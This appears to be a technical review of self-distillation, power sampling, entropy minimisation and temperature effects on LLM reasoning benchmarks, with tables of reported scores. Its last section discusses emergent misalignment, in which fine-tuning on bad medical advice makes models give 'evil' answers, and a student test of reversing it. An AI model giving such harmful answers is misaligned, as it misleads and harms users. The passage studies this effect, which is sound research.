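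Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4% on MATH500, and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA. Phi-3.5-mini gained 1.9 points on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. These are single runs, and the GPQA gain is about 12 questions. Best-of-N came within 1.4 points of the trained Qwen model on MATH500 but reached only 36.5% on GPQA, so GPQA provides somewhat better evidence of an effect that low-compute decoding doesn't reproduce. Talwar and colleagues write that best-of-N beat Power-RLOO on GPQA, but their results table shows Power-RLOO scoring higher for both models that they trained successfully.

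On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction tuning, training collapsed to very short answers. The training target itself causes this. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so a long solution is always unlikely as a whole. Suppose the likeliest 600-token solution to a problem has an average log-probability of −0.033 per token, roughly the level of the likeliest-of-four answers in Tomihari and Sato's experiment. Its total probability is e^(−20), about two in a billion. At α = 4, the combined weight of all long solutions can't exceed the cube of that number, which is less than 10^(−26). A single short non-answer with a probability of one in a million has a weight of 10^(−24). A sample from the power distribution would be the non-answer more than 99% of the time.

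Instruction tuning makes such non-answers much rarer, which is probably why the instruct model avoided this failure. The practical samplers avoid it on base models because they never come close to sampling from their target distribution. Best-of-N shows a mild form of the problem, since ranking the base model's answers by total log-probability did worse than ranking them by average log-probability.

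This also explains why Tomihari and Sato could train a student from the same base model and raise its MATH500 score from 41.0% to 63.1%. The student learned from answers the sampler had actually produced, which were of sensible length, rather than from the exact power distribution. Sampling and reinforcement learning are therefore exactly equivalent in theory, but the useful results on base models come from methods that benefit from not fully reaching their shared target.

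But when Talwar and colleagues sharpened only mildly, to α = 1.5, the trained instruct model solved more MATH500 problems over many attempts (pass@k) than it had before sharpening. At larger values of α, pass@k fell again.

### Reducing entropy by training or by decoding

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tested related methods, with and without training, that make the model more certain of whatever it already favours. EM-FT fine-tunes the model on its own unlabelled outputs to lower the entropy of its next-token distributions. EM-RL uses reinforcement learning with low entropy as the only reward. EM-INF leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the logits during generation.

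The training method EM-RL reportedly helped a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model match or exceed the results of reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled examples. The decoding method EM-INF enabled a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to match or beat GPT-4o on SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark. Both results suggest that the models already had the ability, but because the two results involve different models, we can't use them to measure how much of the training gain the decoding method recovers.

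EM-INF differs slightly from lowering the temperature because, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes, it can reorder the tokens below the top one. A small step of entropy reduction changes the logit of token v in proportion to p(v)(log p(v) + H), where H is the current entropy. Unlikely tokens fall, but the very rarest hardly move, so a large step can push an unlikely token below a rarer one. Very small steps would never change the order, because tokens with equal probability move together. EM-INF uses only the current next-token distribution, so it can't account for what comes later.

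EM-FT has a similar limitation. The entropy of a whole answer depends both on how uncertain the model is in each context and on which contexts it tends to reach. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) separates the gradient into these two parts and finds that fine-tuning on token entropy uses only the first.

Some of the gains from this kind of training may have little to do with reasoning. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports very large improvements for Qwen2.5-Math models, which started at or near zero because they often failed to follow the instructions. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, a single unlabelled example and about ten training steps produced substantial gains, though that is too little training to teach a model much mathematics. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can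 Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* reports that training to raise entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH500 result by 27.4%. If lowering and raising entropy both help the same family of models, part of the benefit probably comes from something other than the change in entropy, such as writing the answer in the expected format.

### Why temperature did so much here

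In Karan and Du's experiments, lowering the temperature added 13 to 19 points for the Qwen models on MATH500, while scores barely changed across the temperatures Apple tried on code. The same change also added 18 to 20 points on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, so the difference between math and code doesn't explain the gap.

The starting settings explain much more. Tomihari and Sato sampled their frozen model at T = 1 with top-k 50, and Talwar and colleagues used T = 1 with no truncation. Apple's frozen Qwen instruct models started at T = 0.7 with top-k 20 and top-p 0.8. Those settings had already removed most of the unlikely tokens, so few were left for a lower temperature to suppress.

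Scores at T = 1 are also an unreliable baseline. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, three papers report 49.8%, 41.0% and 39.0%. Two of them also tested T = 0.25 and report 62.8% and 63.1%. A gain over the frozen model at T = 1 can therefore vary by about 10 points depending on which paper's baseline is used, while a gain over low-temperature sampling is much more stable.

Earlier training matters too. In this table, all scores are for MATH500 and start from ordinary sampling:

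| Model | Ordinary sampling | T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 39.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.1 | 75.4 |
| Tulu-3-8B, tuned on preference data | 47.0 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 36.2 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B after reinforcement learning | 49.2 | 41.2 |

The first two rows come from Talwar and colleagues, the third from Tomihari and Sato, and the last two from Ji and colleagues. The base Qwen model gained 24 points, but its instruct version gained only 2.3. The smaller gain is close to the 1.0 to 1.7 points that Apple gained by tuning the temperature of its own post-trained models. Post-training has usually sharpened such models already. DeepSeek-Math-7B is an exception, since it gained almost nothing without reinforcement learning.

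Apple's headline student also became flatter, whereas the students in this section became sharper. Its effective temperature was 1.44, about twice the frozen model's 0.7, so assuming an ideal fit, it spread probability more evenly than the frozen model among the tokens that survived truncation. Sharpening accounts for most of the gains on MATH500, but it can't explain why Apple's student improved.

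## Measurements on trained models: token probabilities and behaviour on other tasks

If sharpening can't explain why Apple's student improved, the student's token probabilities might show what changed. Zhang and colleagues compared these probabilities with the frozen model's, and also tested the students on mathematics, shell scripts and general knowledge.

### Token probabilities before and after SSD

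The comparison covers Qwen3-30B-Instruct and its student on LiveCodeBench version 6. Zhang and colleagues report four differences:

- With tokens sorted by probability, the student's running total rises faster through the top ranks, so less probability is left in the tail.
- As the evaluation temperature rises, more tokens survive truncation in the student than in the frozen model, which usually keeps close to one.
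- The entropy of the surviving tokens also rises much more in the student.
- The student's higher entropy persists even when both models put about the same total probability on their top 20 tokens.

They take this as evidence that training made locks safer and left more room for exploration at forks. But a student that had only copied the altered distribution could show the same differences. Suppose the frozen model gives one token a probability of 0.85 and another 0.15. Sampling at T = 0.9 and top-p 0.8 keeps only the first. The main training settings (T = 1.6, top-p 0.8) keep both, with target probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. A student that matches these targets exactly, sampled at T = 0.9 and the same top-p, gives the tokens probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, so both are kept. The entropy after truncation is 0.54 for the student and zero for the frozen model, although before truncation both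 models put all their probability on the same two tokens.

The faster rise through the top ranks is harder to predict. In this example, the student's top token has a lower probability than the frozen model's. If the frozen probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, training would keep only the first token and raise its probability to 1. The average curve therefore depends on how many positions of each kind a program contains.

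The comparison also uses the same evaluation temperature for both models. If the student fit its training data perfectly, sampling it at 0.9 would correspond to sampling the frozen model at 1.44 on the retained tokens, so the two models should differ. It would be more useful to compare the student's probabilities with those of the two-stage decoder on the frozen model, because any remaining difference would come from something other than copying.

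### Whether tokens changed rank

A change in how tokens are ranked would be much stronger evidence, because no combination of temperature, top-k and top-p can move one token past another. Zhang and colleagues argue that training can change the ranking, but they report no measurement of this. Their curves can't show it either, because each model's tokens are plotted in that model's own order, so two models could have identical curves even if their most probable tokens differed.

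Other kinds of training do change rankings. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning, at positions where their next-token distributions differ substantially. At these positions, only about 30% of the trained model's top tokens had ranked first before training. With one training method, over 80% of the new top tokens had been in the original top three, and with another, over 90% had. A decoder that preserves rank couldn't reproduce these changes, even where a token moved up only one or two places.

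Supervised fine-tuning can move tokens further in rank. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) generated text with fine-tuned models and looked up each token's rank in the original model. It found substantial shifts at many positions after supervised fine-tuning and fewer after reinforcement learning. SSD also uses supervised fine-tuning, but it should reorder tokens less because its training answers come from the frozen model's own top-ranked tokens.

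The same lookup would work for SSD, using Apple's released students and the corresponding frozen models. Near-ties need care, because slight drift during training can swap two tokens with probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30. A swap between tokens at 0.60 and 0.10 would be clear evidence that the student had departed from its target. Finding out whether the new most likely token was better would require completing the program from both tokens and running the tests.

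### Lock and fork rates

Apple's description of locks and forks doesn't give an exact boundary between them. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) classifies a position as a fork if the top token's probability is below 0.25 and as a lock if it is above 0.65. Positions in between are neither.

Kaur and colleagues studied a different method from SSD. A copy of the model acts as the teacher and is given the solution to a mathematics problem, while the student is given only the problem and is trained to match the teacher's token probabilities. The researchers measured lock and fork rates in the teacher's distribution, with and without the solution in its prompt.

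| Model | Prompt | Forks | Locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | With or without the solution | About 6% | About 78% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | Problem only | 8.3% | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | Problem and full solution | 3.5% | 77% |

The thinking model has the same weights in both rows, so adding the solution to the prompt more than halved the fork rate without training. But the solution is outside information that SSD does not use.

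Kaur and colleagues counted words that suggest deliberation in 7,200 pairs of answers from five thinking models, before and after the models were trained as students. Words such as "check" and "verify" fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, and backtracking words such as "wait" and hedging words such as "maybe" became slightly rarer. The average answer shrank from 19,395 to 15,391 tokens, and all five models became less accurate, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. When a larger teacher guided a student without seeing the solution, the frequency of such words barely changed and accuracy improved, so the declines seem to come from including the solution in the teacher's prompt. Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have shown that losing forks caused the drop in accuracy.

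Nobody appears to have published these rates for an SSD student, and they would need careful interpretation. Under ideal fit at the headline settings, a lock with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 becomes 0.63 and 0.37 and no longer counts as a lock. A lock at 0.95 and 0.05 becomes completely safe, but it already counted as a lock, so the lock rate could fall even if SSD removed distractors exactly as intended. Lowering the temperature of a frozen model also changes the rates, because it raises the top token's probability at every position where the model isn't already certain.

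### Number choice under 29 sampling settings

Sampled text reflects both the model's probabilities and the decoder's changes to them. Ansari (2026) separated the two in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* by asking models for a random integer and calculating the probability of every answer. For each of two common spellings of an integer, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of the tokens by the probability that the model would then stop, and added the two results. Ansari repeated the calculation for greedy decoding and for seven temperatures, each with four truncation settings, which gave 29 exact distributions per model and prompt.

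The study includes 15 pairs of models before and after instruction tuning. The table shows four of these pairs choosing an integer from 1 to 30 at T = 1 without truncation. Distance from uniform is the share of probability that would have to move to make every integer equally likely.

| Model | Distance from uniform, before → after tuning | Favourite, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.135 → 0.966 | 5 → 17 |
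| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 → 0.623 | 25 → 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 → 0.924 | 17 → 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 → 0.260 | 17 → 17 |

All 15 models' distributions became less uniform after tuning, and the most likely number changed in 12 of them. Ordinary truncation had a much smaller effect. Top-p 0.95 changed the distribution by a median of 0.035 and at most 0.082.

Ansari compares each model with a uniform distribution, so doesn't report whether any of the 29 settings brings an untuned model close to its tuned version. Lowering the temperature would make an untuned model more concentrated, but usually on a different number from the one its tuned version favours. If each integer is a single token, temperature and truncation can't change which number is most likely, which would rule out a close match for any strongly concentrated model whose most likely number changed with tuning.

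Some models write numbers one digit at a time, which makes the effect of temperature less predictable. Suppose such a model gives every number from 1 to 30 the same probability. Its first digit is 1 or 2 with probability 22/30 (73%), because most of the numbers start that way. At T = 0.5, this rises to 96%, and single-digit numbers from 4 to 9 nearly disappear. A global setting can therefore reorder whole numbers even though it never reorders the tokens at any step. This could occasionally make the tuned model's most likely number come out on top, but only by chance.

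Tuning also made the models avoid round numbers. When choosing from 1 to 100, the typical untuned model gave multiples of ten, excluding 100, about 92% of the share they would get if all numbers were equally likely. The typical tuned model gave them almost none. This looks difficult to imitate through sampling, because temperature acts only on token probabilities and cannot single out a class of numbers that the untuned model treats much like any other.

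A global setting probably can't reproduce the effects of this training, but that isn't evidence about SSD, because the developers tuned these models on other data rather than on raw samples from the untuned versions. That data isn't public for most of the models and could have given them new preferences. The prompts also differed, since the untuned models were given two worked examples and the tuned ones a chat message.

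A test of whether a decoder matches a student should allow for differences that the hardware alone can produce. Ansari also ran many of the same models on two machines with different number formats. With identical weights and settings, the two distributions typically differed by 0.017, and a tenth of comparisons differed by more than 0.07. In one case, top-p 0.95 kept five integers on one machine and eleven on the other.

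### Scores on other tasks

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results outside competitive programming. AIME is a mathematics competition, MMLU tests general knowledge, and in CruxEval a model predicts a program's inputs or outputs. Each cell gives the frozen model's score, then the student's, in per cent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HumanEval, Python | HumanEval, Shell | CruxEval, input | CruxEval, output | MMLU |
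|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 77.3 → 78.9 | 58.5 → 58.1 | 95.1 → 94.5 | 51.3 → 50.6 | 90.3 → 91.6 | 82.9 → 81.1 | 80.2 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91.3 → 90.6 | 80.5 → 80.1 | 94.5 → 95.1 | 52.5 → 50.6 | 94.4 → 92.5 | 92.4 → 91.6 | 78.7 → 78.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.3 → 55.0 | 44.6 → 43.3 | 87.8 → 88.4 | 47.5 → 31.7 | 85.5 → 86.8 | 77.6 → 77.6 | 70.6 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.0 → 84.3 | 76.7 → 77.7 | 86.0 → 87.2 | 41.1 → 38.6 | 43.0 → 52.4 | 39.5 → 49.6 | 68.7 → 68.7 |
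| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.7 → 0.3 | 2.0 → 0.3 | 65.2 → 67.1 | 25.3 → 29.1 | 33.9 → 38.8 | 5.9 → 10.1 | 68.4 → 68.3 |

Both 30-billion-parameter models stay within 2 points of their original scores on every test of other tasks, including the model whose coding score rose by 12.9 points. The smaller models' scores change more. Qwen3-4B-Instruct loses 6.3 points on AIME 2024 and 15.8 on shell scripts.

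The Shell result is unlikely to be chance. Nine of the ten Shell scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 158, and the tenth is within 0.1 points of one. This suggests that each problem was answered once and that the loss was about 25 problems. Even if the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be at most 5.6 points. The AIME loss is less certain because the test has only 30 problems. When Kaur and colleagues compared the same frozen model with their own student on AIME 2024, the 95% confidence interval was the measured difference plus or minus about 4 points.

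Zhang and colleagues read Llama's answers and found that its mathematics score fell almost to zero because it often wrote a block of code and never gave a final number. The model may have kept its limited mathematical ability but stopped answering in the required form. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a similar problem with a student model that picked up a wordy style from the larger model whose answers it was trained on. The share of the student's answers cut off by the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. The auditors excluded its apparent losses because they couldn't separate lost ability from a change of style.

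A change in format might also explain some of the gains. The frozen Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored only 43.0% on predicting program inputs, while the instruct model of the same size scored 85.5%. This large gap suggests that the thinking model often failed to give answers in the expected form, so part of its 9.4-point gain may come from using that form more often.

### Why a weight change spreads and a sampling setting doesn't have to

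Llama uses the same weights for every prompt. If it represents programming and mathematics problems similarly, an update that makes it more likely to open a code block after a programming problem can also make it more likely to open one after a mathematics problem. SSD's training loss includes only programming problems, so it does not penalise this change.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) traces forgetting after fine-tuning to this kind of overlap between representations. Penalising departures from the model's earlier output probabilities reduced forgetting on held-out material to about 3 points. The penalty worked just as well when it covered only the most likely tokens at each position, but penalising large weights didn't have the same effect. Forgetting therefore depended on whether the model kept its earlier preferences among likely tokens, and SSD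 has no safeguard to preserve those preferences outside programming.

Some of the changes in the table may come from the sampling temperature rather than the weights. Zhang and colleagues report that, throughout their paper, they sample the frozen Qwen3-4B-Instruct at T = 0.7 and its student at T = 1.1. The higher temperature could explain some of the student's losses on shell scripts and mathematics. Running the student at T = 0.7 would show how much of the loss a user could avoid, and running the frozen model with the two-stage decoder would show whether the altered distribution alone causes the loss.

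Llama's switch to code is harder to attribute to sampling. The Llama student had a lower effective temperature than the frozen model, which should favour the frozen model's usual answer format. Unless the frozen model already preferred to answer these problems with code, training must have changed the preferred format.

A server can change the sampling settings for each request while keeping the same frozen weights in memory, but the student's changes apply to every request. Sampling can reverse some of these changes. For example, if training had perfectly copied a temperature of 1.6 without truncation, sampling the student at about 0.44 would restore the frozen model's behaviour at 0.7. Sampling can't restore tokens that training has pushed far down the ranking, or a lost habit of answering in numbers. To recover those, the server would need to keep the original weights as well. This needs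 less memory if developers store the fine-tuning as an adapter, a small set of added weights that the server can switch off.

### SSD on a misaligned model

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data can also make it give stereotypically "evil" answers in unrelated settings, an effect called emergent misalignment (*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*). In a 2026 course report, two Stanford students tested whether SSD could reverse this effect.

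One experiment started with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a small adapter trained on bad medical advice. In each of ten rounds of SSD, using Apple's headline sampling settings, the current model answered 1,024 prompts and was then trained on its answers. Each version answered eight questions 50 times each, and another model judged the answers. The share of misaligned answers fell from 17.5% to 13.5%, a relative reduction of 23%. Random changes of the same size to the adapter left the share at 16.5% to 17.5%.

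That reduction is 16 answers out of 400, about 1.6 standard errors, and the students ran the experiment only once. A second experiment, which trained a fresh adapter on top of the misaligned model, is somewhat stronger evidence. The rate fell from 10.2% to 5.8% on a mildly misaligned version, but rose from 15.2% to 19.0% on a version with the harmful adapter amplified five times. The rise could be due to chance, but SSD clearly didn't repair that model.

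The students attribute both results to truncation. In the mild version, harmful tokens were mostly in the tail, so truncation kept them out of the training samples. In the severe version, more of them were likely enough to remain after truncation, and training reinforced them. When the students asked for historical dinner guests, for example, the dictators' names on a list had a combined probability of 0.23% as the next token in the mild version and 1.58% in the severe one.

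If this explanation is right, a decoder should remove the same tail without any training. The report has no decode-only baseline. It samples all answers at T = 1 and never applies top-k 20 and top-p 0.8 to the misaligned model itself. That test would need only 400 more answers per model. The omission is common. Prasad and Pal (2026) note in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* that safety evaluations usually treat sampling temperature as a fixed detail.

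However, copying the altered distribution can't fully explain this result. If each round fitted its target exactly, ten rounds at T = 1.6 would compound to a temperature of about 110, making the surviving tokens almost equally likely. The answers instead became more coherent, so each round must have moved the model only a small part of the way towards its target.

The scoring method adds another uncertainty. The students used questions and judging prompts from earlier work on emergent misalignment, and the LessWrong post *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that this method overcounts misalignment. The method found apparent misalignment even in models fine-tuned on harmless data, and a reading of the answers showed that several types didn't fit the definition.
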